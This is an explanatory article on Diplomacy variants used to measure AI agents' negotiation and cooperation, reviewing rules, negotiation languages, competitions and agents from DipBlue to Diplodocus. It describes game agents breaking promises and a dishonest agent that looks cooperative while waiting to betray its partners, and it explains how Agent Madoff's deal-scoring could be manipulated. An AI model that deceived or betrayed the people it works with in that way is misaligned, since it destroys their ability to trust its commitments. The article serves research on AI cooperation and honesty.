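# Diplomacy Variants for Measuring Cooperation and Negotiation in AI Agents

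## How Diplomacy works and which skills a win mixes together

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer created it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Each player commands the armies and fleets of one great power and tries to take most of the map's key provinces. Before every move the players negotiate, often in private. Then they write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and nobody has to do what they promised. The only element of chance is the random draw for countries at the start.

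AI researchers have worked on Diplomacy since the 1980s. Chess and Go have two opposing sides with nothing to negotiate, but a Diplomacy player faces six rivals and needs help from some of them. This makes the game well suited to studying how AI agents bargain, cooperate and cheat. However, a program can win for many different reasons, so it is hard to tell which abilities produced a win. Researchers have therefore changed the rules to study fewer abilities at a time, for instance by removing conversation or making promises enforceable. These changed games are called Diplomacy variants, and the ordinary game is called Standard Diplomacy.

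### The rules of Standard Diplomacy

The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 are supply centers. The number of centers a player owns limits how many units they can keep. In Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the rulebook, Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey each start with three centers and three units. Russia starts with four of each, and the other twelve centers start unoccupied. Every unit has the same strength, and a province can hold only one unit.

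A game year consists of a Spring turn, a Fall turn and a Winter adjustment. In Spring and Fall, the players talk and then give each unit one order. A unit can hold, move to a neighboring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. After Fall, each player takes any supply center one of their units occupies, and keeps it even if the unit leaves, until a rival's unit ends a Fall turn there. In Winter, a player with more units than centers must remove the surplus. A player with fewer units than centers may choose to build more, up to the number of centers, but only in vacant home centers they still control.

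A player wins by controlling 18 centers, a majority. The survivors can also agree to a draw, and they often do, because the others tend to unite against anyone who pulls ahead. About 60 percent of the human games that *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) collected to train an AI player ended in draws.

Most of the negotiation is about support orders. All units are equally strong, so a unit can't dislodge another without support from a third unit, which gives up its own move to help. The supporting unit can belong to a different player. For example, a position simplified from the rulebook's sample game has four units: a Turkish army in Bulgaria, a Russian fleet in Rumania, an Austrian army in Serbia, and an Austrian fleet in Greece. Turkey owns the supply center in Bulgaria and wants the one in Rumania.

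1. Turkey attacks alone. The army in Bulgaria moves on Rumania and the Russian fleet holds. The strengths are one against one, so nothing moves.
2. Austria helps. The army in Serbia supports the Turkish move, which makes it two against one. The Turkish army enters Rumania, and the Russian fleet must retreat or disband.
3. Austria promises the same help and then orders its Serbian army into Bulgaria, with support from the fleet in Greece. The Turkish attack fails for lack of support, so the Turkish army is still in Bulgaria when an Austrian attack of strength two arrives and drives it out.

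Austria could also break its word more quietly, by ordering the army in Serbia to hold. The plan can also fail even if everyone is honest. An attack on a supporting unit normally cuts the support, even if the attack fails, so a Russian army moving from Budapest against Serbia would have saved Rumania. A support order must also match the supported move exactly, so a player who writes the wrong destination gives no help. Turkey sees everyone's orders afterwards and learns what Austria did, but it is harder to know whether Austria lied, changed its mind or made a mistake.

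### Messages and payoffs

Players call their messages press. In full-press games they may say anything to anyone. In restricted-press games they must use a fixed formal language, which lets a program propose peace, an alliance or a particular set of orders without understanding English. No-press games have no messages. Moves work the same way in all three. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) point out in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* that a conversation affects the game only if it leads somebody to choose different orders.

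Under the ordinary rules, these messages are what game theorists call cheap talk: players give up nothing by sending them and are not bound by them. Cheap talk can still be useful. In the second case above, Turkey and Austria both want their orders to match, so each has a reason to tell the truth and to listen. Their messages become less reliable when one of them would gain more from the third case.

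How often that happens depends on the payoffs. Standard Diplomacy is a zero-sum game, in which the players compete for a fixed total and one player's gain is always a loss to others. This holds even for draws, although the way of dividing a draw matters a good deal. Suppose three players survive with 17, 10 and 7 centers. One common system gives each of them a third of the points. Another, which *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) uses, gives player $i$ the share

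$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where $C_i$ is that player's number of centers. The three shares are then about 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. The weakest player should be delighted with a draw under the first system and much less so under the second, where grabbing one more center first would raise the share. The board and the moves are the same in both.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. A zero-sum game has no Pareto improvements when all players are counted. Turkey and Austria can both gain from an alliance, but Russia loses as a result. In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs have no fixed total, so all the players can gain together or lose together.

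A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. Suppose two neighbors each keep an army on their common border, though both would rather spend the resources elsewhere. If withdrawing alone invites an invasion, guarding the border is an equilibrium, even though joint withdrawal would be a Pareto improvement. Because the definition considers only one player changing strategy at a time, two players may still be able to gain by plotting together.

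In self-play, copies of the same agent fill every seat in a game. Researchers use it to train and test agents. In 2022 Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented Cicero, an AI system from Meta that negotiates in English, and explained why self-play is less reliable in Diplomacy than in chess. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, certain self-play methods converge on a strategy that nobody can beat on average. This guarantee doesn't hold when cooperation matters, because the copies may settle on habits that work among themselves but confuse other players. For this reason, one algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did badly in games with several humans.

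### Why a win cannot be credited to one ability

Seven equally good players would each win at most one game in seven. An agent that wins twice as often is clearly doing something better than its rivals, but several skills could explain it, and the Rumania example involves all of them. Tactics is seeing that two units can take the province, and that Bulgaria is exposed once its army attacks. Prediction is the Russian player guessing the plan and cutting the support. Players must also vary their own moves somewhat at random or opponents will learn to exploit them, as Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. Coordination is getting two players' orders to fit together. Persuasion is getting Austria to help when it had other plans, and deceit is Austria hiding what it intends to do.

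Persuasion and deceit are the hardest skills to observe because both depend on what players intended. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) therefore record the orders each player plans before any conversation. If the final orders move away from that plan and toward what another player suggested, the message counts as persuasion. If a player commits to an order but leaves it out of their final orders, that counts as a broken commitment. Human players separately marked the messages they considered lies. Broken commitments and lies only partly overlap, since some broken commitments are honest mistakes and a player can lie about something other than their next move.

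Decent evidence links negotiation to winning among human players. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages in online games for eight tactics, such as building rapport, apologizing and discussing moves. All eight correlated with the supply centers a player gained that year, and eventual winners used the tactics more than losers did even when the two held the same number of centers. The correlations are modest, though, between 0.13 and 0.24. The strongest was for discussing concrete moves, but players who already have a good plan would be expected to do more of that, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the talking and how much from the plan.

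Results can also change a great deal without any improvement in negotiation. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, ran general-purpose language models in full-press games and found that many of them kept ordering their units to hold. After the team rewrote the instructions to demand attacks, Devstral-Small, a fairly small model playing France, went from three wins in ten games to nine. Ten games is a small sample, but the jump is large, and the new instructions taught the model nothing about forming alliances. In a separate experiment, the same team told various models to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked much better on Mistral-Small than reasoning or appeals to fairness, so the persuasion scores depend partly on how it responds, as well as on the model being tested.

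Even the starting country affects an agent's chance of winning. In Paquette and colleagues' data, Turkey won 7.2 percent of games and Italy 3.6 percent, so an agent that drew Turkey too often would look better than it is.

### Three kinds of rule change

A variant can ban messages between players, who then can't persuade or lie in words but still need tactics and must predict each other's moves. They can also still coordinate to some extent, because supporting another player's unit without being asked signals friendliness.

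A variant can change whether agreements bind. If a contract restricts what both parties may do next turn, neither can betray the other on anything it covers, but they still have to find a deal that both want. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, simple games in which each player gains by letting the other down. Contracts and neutral mediators did most to restore cooperation between capable models. These experiments did not use Diplomacy, but they suggest that a model that refuses to cooperate under one set of rules may still be able to cooperate.

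The third possibility is to change what players are rewarded for. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) argue that Standard Diplomacy is a poor test of cooperation because its payoffs always add up to the same total, so a measure of group welfare can't distinguish one style of play from another. Their variant, Welfare Diplomacy, rewards players for owning more centers than they have units, which all seven can do at once.

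### Four abilities that experiments can confuse

Cooperative capability is an agent's skill at reaching goals it shares with others. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) divides it into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and laws. It also warns that some of these skills are closely related to coercive ones. For example, knowing what Turkey wants is equally useful to Austria whether it plans to work with Turkey or betray it.

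Willingness to cooperate is separate from skill. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, but the two are often hard to separate in experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a failure to cooperate reveals a lack of ability only in games where nobody has a reason to defect. In mixed-motive games, where private and common interests diverge, the cause is unclear. Diplomacy is such a game for any two players considering an alliance. Evaluators also cannot infer cooperation from general ability. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), groups of ten copies of one model worked on tasks together. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible output, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. The experiment covered only eight models, too few to rule out a link between general ability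 and cooperation, but it shows that the stronger model is not always the better partner.

Honesty is the match between what an agent says it intends and what it actually intends. An agent that announces an invasion and then carries it out is honest but uncooperative, while a dishonest agent can look cooperative for years as it waits for a good moment to betray its partners. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, is motivated partly by the concern that such opportunism looks like goodwill when agents are judged only by their cooperation rates and final payoffs.

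Resistance to exploitation is how well an agent holds up when others try to take advantage of it. Researchers usually measure the reverse, exploitability, as how much a player or coalition can gain by abandoning the policy that everyone else follows. Self-play scores can completely hide this weakness. Seven copies of an agent that always keeps its word and never guards its borders would get along very well, but a different agent replacing one of them could capture one undefended supply center after another.

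## Early tournaments between negotiators sharing one tactical engine

In January 2002, a group of programmers set out to build the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE), a common environment in which their Diplomacy programs could compete. According to the *DAIDE* page of Diplomacy AI - Albert, David Norman provided a game server and a program that let humans join in. The programmers also wrote a formal language for restricted-press games.

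### A formal language for negotiation

DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* (2010) divides the language into 14 levels, numbered from 0 to 130, and each level includes everything below it. At level 0, players send no messages to each other. Level 10 adds peace and alliances, level 20 adds proposals about particular orders, and level 30 lets a player bundle several proposals into one. Much higher levels add accusations, conditional offers and explanations.

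Every word is a three-letter code. In the Rumania example, Turkey could ask for Austria's help with this level 30 message:

```
PRP (AND (XDO ((TUR AMY BUL) MTO RUM))
         (XDO ((AUS AMY SER) SUP (TUR AMY BUL) MTO RUM))
         (DMZ (AUS) (BUL)))
```

PRP means "I propose", AND joins the parts into a package, and XDO means that a player will give a certain order. In English the message reads: "I propose that my army in Bulgaria moves to Rumania, that your army in Serbia supports the move, and that Austria stays out of Bulgaria." DMZ stands for demilitarized zone, and here it rules out the betrayal that lost Turkey its army in the earlier example. Austria should accept or reject the package as a whole. The server doesn't check whether anyone keeps an agreement, and level 80 has codes for accusing a player of breaking one and for apologizing.

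Any DAIDE bot that makes this offer sends almost exactly these codes, so it can't make the offer sound warm, urgent or conveniently vague, as a human player could. It can still persuade through its choice of what to offer, to whom and when. From level 60 it can also insist on a deal, which warns the other player that a refusal will damage relations. A bot can also lie by accepting the package and then ordering something else.

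Few DAIDE bots got very far up the levels. The best by 2015 was Jason van Hal's Albert, also the only one available at level 30. *Coding Press*, a set of programming notes on Albert, describes a peace agreement as the basic start to a relationship. Albert proposes peace to one power at a time. But Albert also chose its own moves, so its success is weak evidence of how well it negotiated.

### Trust and betrayal in DipBlue

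Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis (2015) built DipBlue, a bot that relied on negotiation as its main advantage. It ran on DipGame, a testbed that used DAIDE's server with a different message language. DipBlue offers peace to everyone at the start, then proposes alliances against the strongest power that isn't already an ally. It also keeps a trust score for each rival, which falls when the rival attacks or breaks a deal. A low score makes DipBlue more likely to attack that rival and less likely to keep promises to it. DipBlue can therefore betray a partner without having planned to when it made the promise.

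The team played 70 games in each of several line-ups, mostly against DumbBot, a simple program that never negotiates. DipBlue achieved its best average rank alongside Naive, a version that negotiates but can't detect a broken deal. When two DipBlues played together, both did worse than DipBlue had with Naive, though still better than a version with no negotiation. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a player performs worse when others detect its betrayals. But replacing Naive with a second DipBlue adds a partner that can both detect betrayals and commit them, so part of the loss may come from the partner's own betrayals.

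Another result shows why negotiation is hard to isolate. Against six DumbBots, which do not negotiate, DipBlue finished in position 4.63 on average, compared with 4.3 for the version without negotiation or trust. The team suspects that the trust score made DipBlue too aggressive toward its neighbors. The gap of 0.33 may well be chance, because it is about one standard error for two averages of 70 games, given that final ranks among seven equal players have a standard deviation of 2. Still, a feature meant for negotiation was changing DipBlue's moves in games without any negotiation. To measure negotiating skill separately, researchers needed to keep the tactics fixed.

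### One tactical module for every negotiator

D-Brane, a bot by Dave de Jonge and Carles Sierra, made these tournaments possible because its negotiation algorithm and its move-choosing module are separate pieces of software. Another programmer can replace the negotiator without changing the tactics. If seven rival negotiators all use D-Brane's tactical module, none of them can win through better tactics, so consistent differences in their results should come from the deals they make.

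de Jonge (2016), in *The BANDANA Framework v1.3*, describes the software that lets such agents negotiate. BANDANA extends DipGame and has a simpler language than DAIDE, with only two kinds of promise. An order commitment names a year, a phase and an order, for example that the army in Holland will move to Belgium in Spring 1902. A demilitarized zone names a year, a phase, some powers and some provinces that those powers will not enter. A deal can contain any number of both. BANDANA's formal deals have no general term for peace or alliance, so two players who want a lasting peace must spell it out province by province and phase by phase.

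With the shared module, a turn works roughly as follows:

1. The negotiator asks the tactical module what each power would do if nobody made any deals.
2. It proposes deals and answers other agents' proposals until time runs out. Agents don't take turns, so anyone can make or accept an offer at any moment.
3. Once everyone involved in a deal has accepted it, a program called the Notary checks that it doesn't conflict with earlier deals and confirms it. Until then, any of them can still withdraw.
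4. The tactical module chooses orders for all the player's units and obeys the confirmed deals.

BANDANA itself does not enforce agreements. De Jonge calls a confirmed deal binding but warns that no mechanism makes players obey it, and recommends that agents remember who has broken a promise. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019), which describes an entry in the 2017 competition, explains that agents there could not break promises because the tactical module they shared, D-Brane's, always carried them out. An agent with a different module could have cheated. Even in the competition, a deal lapsed if events made it impossible, for instance if the army that had promised support from Belgium never got there.

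### The 2017 and 2018 competitions

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual contest for programs that bargain, introduced a Diplomacy league in 2017. Entrants wrote a negotiation algorithm and attached it to D-Brane's tactical module. In earlier years, ANAC agents had used a framework called GENIUS, in which each agent could calculate any deal's value to itself with a formula. Diplomacy has no such formula, so an agent can only estimate what a deal is worth. The value of Austria's support in Rumania, for example, depends on what everyone else does this turn and on what Turkey can do with Rumania later. ANAC held a second event, the Diplomacy Challenge, in 2018.

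In *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy*, de Jonge, Baarslag and colleagues (2019) found that no algorithm in either year performed significantly better than a baseline agent that did not negotiate. Their separate experiments indicated that forming coalitions and coordinating moves are essential parts of the game, so the entrants had failed to capture the available gains from cooperation.

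### Why negotiation did not help

The most likely explanation is that the negotiators were weak. According to de Jonge, finding good deals to propose is probably the hardest part of writing a negotiating agent, and the solutions could be crude. Agent Madoff, for example, gives every province a fixed value for the whole game, based on whether it is a supply center and how many supply centers it borders. To estimate what other players will accept, it assumes they judge offers as it does. It mostly uses deals defensively, to deflect attacks and to stop two players' units from colliding.

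Suppose Agent Madoff plays Austria and Turkey asks it to support the attack on Rumania. It calculates its probability of accepting as

$$p = 0.2F_T + 0.1(1-S_T) + 0.5(1-N) + 0.1S_R + 0.1F_R$$

where $F_T$ and $F_R$ are the friendliness of Turkey and Russia toward Austria, $S_T$ and $S_R$ are their strengths, and $N$ is how much Austria needs the army elsewhere. All of these lie between 0 and 1. If both neighbors have been neutral, Turkey has four centers, Russia has five and the army in Serbia was only going to hold, then $p$ is about 0.51. For values between 0.4 and 0.8 the agent decides at random, so here it practically flips a coin.

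The final term looks like a mistake. Tan calls $F$ "hostility", but $F$ goes up when a power supports Austria and down when it attacks. $p$ rises to 0.56 if Russia has been Austria's best friend and falls to 0.46 if it has been Austria's worst enemy. Under the published formula, Agent Madoff is therefore slightly more willing to help attack its friends than its enemies.

A rival could also exploit how Agent Madoff judges packages. It averages the scores of a package's parts and accepts anything above 0.8. A request to move an army to an empty province that is worse than its planned destination scores 0.2. Agent Madoff accepts any demilitarized zone that doesn't affect its current plans, and if that counts as a score of 1, a rival could add four such zones and raise the average to 0.84. Agent Madoff would then accept the bad move, and because deals are binding, the tactical module would carry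 it out.

Agent Madoff was only one entry, and its published description may not exactly match its final code. But sophisticated negotiators had struggled before. Tan mentions an earlier bot, Diplomat, which traded favors through auctions and reportedly still performed worse than DumbBot.

A negotiator's results also depend on its partners. Agent Madoff rejects every proposal about a future phase, on the grounds that the future is too unpredictable to commit to. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that an opponent offering a three-year alliance would get no more from Agent Madoff than one offering nothing. Even an excellent negotiator may have struggled to beat the baseline with such partners. DipBlue's experiments offer some support for this, since Naive did slightly better when one of its opponents was Slave, a version that accepts every feasible request.

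The tactical module may also be partly responsible. It always carried out deals, so a promised support did reach the board. But an agreement is often valuable for what it allows a player to do elsewhere. If France promises to stay out of Burgundy, Germany benefits most by sending the army that guarded the border to fight Russia. The module made that decision, and the negotiator could influence it only through further deals. The coalition experiments show that cooperation helps players, but a coalition needs a common plan as well as a list of permitted and forbidden moves for the current turn.

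The competition may have had too few games to detect a small improvement, but probably enough to detect a large one. In a field where equal players would average fourth place, about 30 games are usually enough to detect an agent whose true average rank is third, but detecting one that averages 3.75 takes closer to 500. The starting countries add a lot of noise. In DipBlue's experiments, bots won 0.36 percent of games with the worst country and 44.5 percent with the best. More games don't always help. DipBlue and its version without negotiation play deterministically, so two DipBlues and five copies of the other version can produce only 21 different games, one for each pair of countries the DipBlues might draw. The competition's null result is therefore good evidence that nobody had found a strong negotiating strategy by 2018. It is much weaker evidence that nobody's deals helped at all, and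 it doesn't show that negotiation is useless in Diplomacy.

### What the shared module leaves out

Giving every negotiator the same tactical engine makes it easier to attribute a win to negotiation, and DeepMind's later negotiators also share one move policy. But the results then apply to negotiation with that engine. A negotiator that proposes bold joint attacks might do well with an engine that can carry them out and badly with a cautious one, and a tournament with a single engine can't show this.

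Sharing the module also makes prediction unusually easy. Agent Madoff can use it to predict where a rival's army will go before any deals, and the rival's own module works the same way. A human player has to guess this from the rival's past behavior and what it says.

Neither DipGame nor BANDANA supports convoys, so both implement a slightly reduced version of Diplomacy. England's armies cannot leave Britain without a convoy, so an English player has to rely on fleets and has less to offer an ally on the continent.

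The largest loss in this setup was deceit. Agents in the 2017 competition could make misleading offers, but they could not break a confirmed deal that was still possible to keep. Trust scores like DipBlue's were of little use there, because entrants never had to judge whether the other player would honor a deal, only whether the deal was good for them.

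## Diplomacy without messages

From 2019, researchers made faster progress by training neural networks to play no-press Diplomacy, which leaves out negotiation. Paquette and colleagues chose this version so that an agent could learn how the game works before it had to learn a language. Even without negotiation, the game was hard, because a unit has about 26 legal orders on average and a player chooses orders for all units at once. A player with ten units has more than 100 trillion possible combinations of orders.

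### What players can still do

Without messages, tactics and prediction matter just as much, and players can still cooperate by using orders as signals. Austria can show friendship with an unrequested support, or suggest a plan for next turn by supporting an attack that Turkey hasn't ordered. Paquette and colleagues mention that players can propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter.

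Signals like these are vague. Austria can show that it wants to help, but it can't offer three years of peace in return for Rumania or explain why it attacked last year.

### Learning from human games

Paquette and colleagues collected 156,468 human games and trained their agent, DipNet, to imitate the players. About two thirds of the games had private conversations, but the dataset did not include the messages. DipNet is a neural network that predicts each player's orders from the board and the previous turn's orders. It chooses orders one unit at a time and takes its earlier choices into account, so that a support order can match the move it supports. It predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly only 23.5 percent of the time, but it still beat the older programs. One DipNet playing against six copies of Albert won 28.9 percent of 208 games, about twice the one in seven expected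 of an equal player.

The team also measured cooperation by counting how often players supported another power's unit. They called such a support effective if the attack or defense would have failed without it.

| Games | Share of supports given to another power | Share of those that were effective |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| Humans, public messages only | 11.8% | 12.1% |
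| Humans, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after self-play training | 9.1% | 5.3% |

People supported foreign units about equally often with and without private messages, but with messages the support was three times as likely to change the result on the board. Paquette and colleagues conclude that talking makes cooperation more effective. It probably does, although part of the difference may arise because different people choose to play each kind of game. The measure also doesn't count supports that changed nothing on the board but may have worked as signals between silent players.

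DipNet's supports were effective more often than those of humans playing no-press games. This may be because most of its training games allowed players to exchange messages, so it copied orders that people had agreed on in messages it never saw. Further training by self-play made its cooperation less effective, a problem that became much clearer in 2021.

### Sampled Best Response

An agent that imitates people also copies their mistakes. Anthony and colleagues therefore looked for a way to improve on the imitated policy, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible set of orders in each position. A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against the fixed policies of everyone else. Diplomacy is far too large to calculate one exactly, so their method, Sampled Best Response, approximates it for a single turn:

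1. Sample several sets of orders that the other six players might give, using a policy that predicts their play.
2. Sample several candidate sets of orders for the player's own units.
3. Try every candidate against every sample, and let a neural network estimate how good each resulting position is for the player.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average.

In symbols, with $B$ samples $b_1, \dots, b_B$ of the others' orders, the estimated value of candidate $c$ in position $s$ is

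$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} v\big(T(s,(c,b_k))\big)$$

where $T$ gives the next position and $v$ is the network's estimate of its value.

For example, suppose it is Fall and Austria owns Serbia and Greece, both of which are empty. A Turkish army in Bulgaria and an Austrian army in Albania can each move to either province, but if both choose the same one, neither gets in. Say taking Serbia is worth 2 to Turkey, taking Greece is worth 1, and Austria loses whatever Turkey gains. If the Austrian army goes to Serbia in eight of ten samples and to Greece in the other two, attacking Serbia is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average and attacking Greece is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so Turkey should attack Greece.

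Anthony and colleagues used this method in a training loop, a form of policy iteration. Agents using Sampled Best Response played many games against themselves, new networks learned to predict the agents' orders and the results, and the next round of games used the new networks. Strategies can cycle in this kind of training. If Turkey always attacks Greece, Austria should always guard Greece, and then Turkey should switch to Serbia. The team's strongest version, FPPI-2, responds to opponents drawn from all earlier rounds of training, which makes it harder for the agent to succeed by beating only the latest strategy.

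One FPPI-2 agent scored 19.4 percent against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored only 0.8 percent against six FPPI-2 agents. The new agents were clearly stronger, but a single one gained surprisingly little against players trained to imitate humans. They also remained easy to exploit. The best exploiter using Sampled Best Response won 48 percent of its games against six copies of its target.

### Equilibrium search by regret matching

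Sampled Best Response improves one player's orders against a fixed guess about everyone else's. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) instead adjusts all seven players' policies together. Its agent, SearchBot, starts from a "blueprint", a network trained to imitate above-average human players. Each turn, the blueprint generates the most likely sets of orders for each power, usually about five sets per unit. SearchBot then looks for an approximate equilibrium among these options, assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards. It evaluates each outcome by simulating two or three more rounds of moves with the blueprint, then using a network to estimate the final scores.

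SearchBot finds the equilibrium by regret matching. In each round, every player draws an action at random from their current policy. Each player then works out how much better or worse every alternative would have done against the actions the others drew. The running total for an action is its regret:

$$R_i^{t+1}(a) = R_i^t(a) + v_i(a, a_{-i}^*) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i^t(a')\, v_i(a', a_{-i}^*)$$

Here $v_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $a_{-i}^*$ is what the others drew, and the final term is the average payoff of the current policy $\pi_i^t$. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

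$$\pi_i^{t}(a) = \frac{\max\{0, R_i^{t}(a)\}}{\sum_{a'} \max\{0, R_i^{t}(a')\}}$$

If no action has positive regret, all actions are equally likely.

In the Serbia and Greece example, Turkey's regrets start at zero, and it has a 50 percent chance of making each attack. Suppose the first draw sends the Turkish army to Greece and the Austrian army to Serbia. Against that Austrian move, attacking Serbia is worth 0 and attacking Greece is worth 1, so Turkey's policy was worth 0.5 on average. Subtracting this average gives regrets of −0.5 for Serbia and 0.5 for Greece, so Turkey will certainly attack Greece in round 2. Austria makes the same kind of calculation and also moves to Greece.

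| Round | Turkey's chance of attacking Serbia | Turkish move | Austrian move | Regret for Serbia afterwards | Regret for Greece afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Greece | Serbia | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0% | Greece | Greece | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 75% | | | | |

The policies keep swinging, but their averages settle. On average, Turkey attacks Serbia one time in three and Greece two times in three, while Austria guards Serbia two times in three. Turkey attacks Serbia less often, even though it is the more valuable province, because Austria guards it more often. Either attack is worth 2/3 on average, so Turkey can't gain by changing its policy. Austria can't gain by changing its policy either.

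As with self-play, the guarantee of reaching such an equilibrium doesn't extend to seven players. With seven, regret matching is only guaranteed to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. It was therefore unclear whether regret matching would produce good play in a game with alliances.

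The search can change the blueprint's choices a lot. In one run on the opening turn, the blueprint gave Turkey a 62 percent chance of playing a common opening that moves the army in Smyrna to Constantinople. After the search, this chance fell to 3 percent, and the chance of a version that sends the army to Armenia, on Russia's border, rose from 25 to 83 percent. In full games, one SearchBot scored 51.1 percent against six DipNets, and one DipNet scored 0.7 percent against six SearchBots.

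### Results against people and exploiters

Gray and colleagues entered SearchBot anonymously in 116 games on the Diplomacy website webdiplomacy.net. It scored 26.6 percent on average, with a standard error of 3.2, against 14.3 percent for the average player, a margin far too large to be luck. Its rating, which adjusts for the strength of opponents, placed it 17th of 901 no-press players. The team fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of play, so the score and ranking cover several similar versions of the agent.

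A good average score against people doesn't show that an agent is hard to exploit, because most opponents aren't studying its weaknesses. Gray and colleagues define exploitability as

$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big(\max_{\pi_i^*} v_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) - v_i(\pi)\Big)$$

The formula averages a lone player's greatest possible gain from switching policy over the $N = 7$ seats.

To look for weaknesses in the bots, the team invited the players who came first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play repeatedly against six copies of a bot. In 35 games against each bot, the humans averaged 39.1 percent against DipNet, 22.5 percent against the blueprint and 5.7 percent against SearchBot. They always met SearchBot last, so practice should have helped them. Their score against SearchBot equals two wins in 35 games, and a player as strong as the bot would do that badly about one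 time in ten. The test is good evidence that the experts found no large weakness in SearchBot, but it can't rule out a small one.

SearchBot was too slow to train against directly, so Gray and colleagues trained a faster network to copy it, then trained an agent to exploit the copy. The agent scored at least 42 percent, compared with at least 54 percent against the blueprint. They argue that SearchBot itself is almost certainly less exploitable than its copy. This is plausible, since the copy plays without search, but they did not measure it.

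SearchBot also sometimes kept attacking players it should have joined when one power was about to win and the others needed to unite. The team confirmed that in some positions this happened because none of the sampled orders would have prevented the loss. Another possible cause is that the network receives only the board and the latest orders, so it may not predict how players will react to being attacked. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who reviewed seven of the games, gave one of them two out of ten because SearchBot, playing France, kept fighting Germany while another player won. In another game, he praised it for successfully signaling an alliance with Turkey.

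### Conventions without human data

In chess and Go, agents have become superhuman without studying any human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) tests this approach in Diplomacy with an agent called DORA, which starts with random networks and learns by playing itself. On each turn, DORA uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium, and its networks learn to predict the equilibrium's orders and value. It also tries small changes to promising orders, because the network may never propose some of the best orders itself.

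In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA won 87 percent of 26 games against five leading human players, one of them ranked first on webdiplomacy.net. Its win rate was 78 percent after adjusting for lucky choices. An agent trained to exploit DORA won 90.5 percent of games against it, so an agent can be superhuman and still have large weaknesses.

The results were much stranger with seven players. One DORA scored 11.0 percent against six SearchBots, which is below average, but one SearchBot scored only 1.1 percent against six DORAs. If one agent were simply better, it should have done well in both tests. DORA also did badly against agents almost identical to itself. When the team trained a second DORA from a different random starting point, a lone copy of one scored only 7.5 percent against six copies of the other, and only 3.2 percent with the roles reversed.

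This is most likely because each group had settled on its own conventions. Suppose Turkey and Austria both want Russia out of Rumania. Turkey can attack from Bulgaria with Austrian support, or Austria can attack from Serbia with Turkish support. Both plans are equilibria, because they work and neither player can do better by changing only their own move. But if both attack, neither gets in, and if both support, no one attacks. Without messages to agree on a plan, players who have always used the first will keep failing to coordinate with players who have always used the second, even if all of them are competent.

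Starting from human data helped. One agent began with networks trained on human data and kept choosing its candidate orders from the human-trained policy during training games. It scored 36.3 percent against six SearchBots, but its score in this test fell to 28.4 percent as training increased from 50,000 to 300,000 updates.

### Staying close to human play

The next step was to reward an agent for winning and penalize it for straying from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built on an earlier search method called piKL, in which each player maximizes

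$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected score, $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates humans, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's policy is from it. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the expected score $Q(a)$ of each action is fixed, the best policy is

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people in Turkey's position attack Rumania 80 percent of the time and support Austria's attack on it 20 percent of the time, but supporting would raise Turkey's expected score by 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent supports Austria 22 percent of the time, which is close to the human rate. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it does so 40 percent of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ it almost always does.

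An agent that uses a single value of $\lambda$ has to trade off predicting people well against playing well. The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, avoids this by modeling the other players as a mixture of types with different values of $\lambda$, some of which stay close to the imitation policy while others calculate more. It chooses its own orders with a very small $\lambda$, so it plays to win while expecting fairly human play from everyone else. Because training uses the same method, the agent also learns the value of positions that arise among humanlike players.

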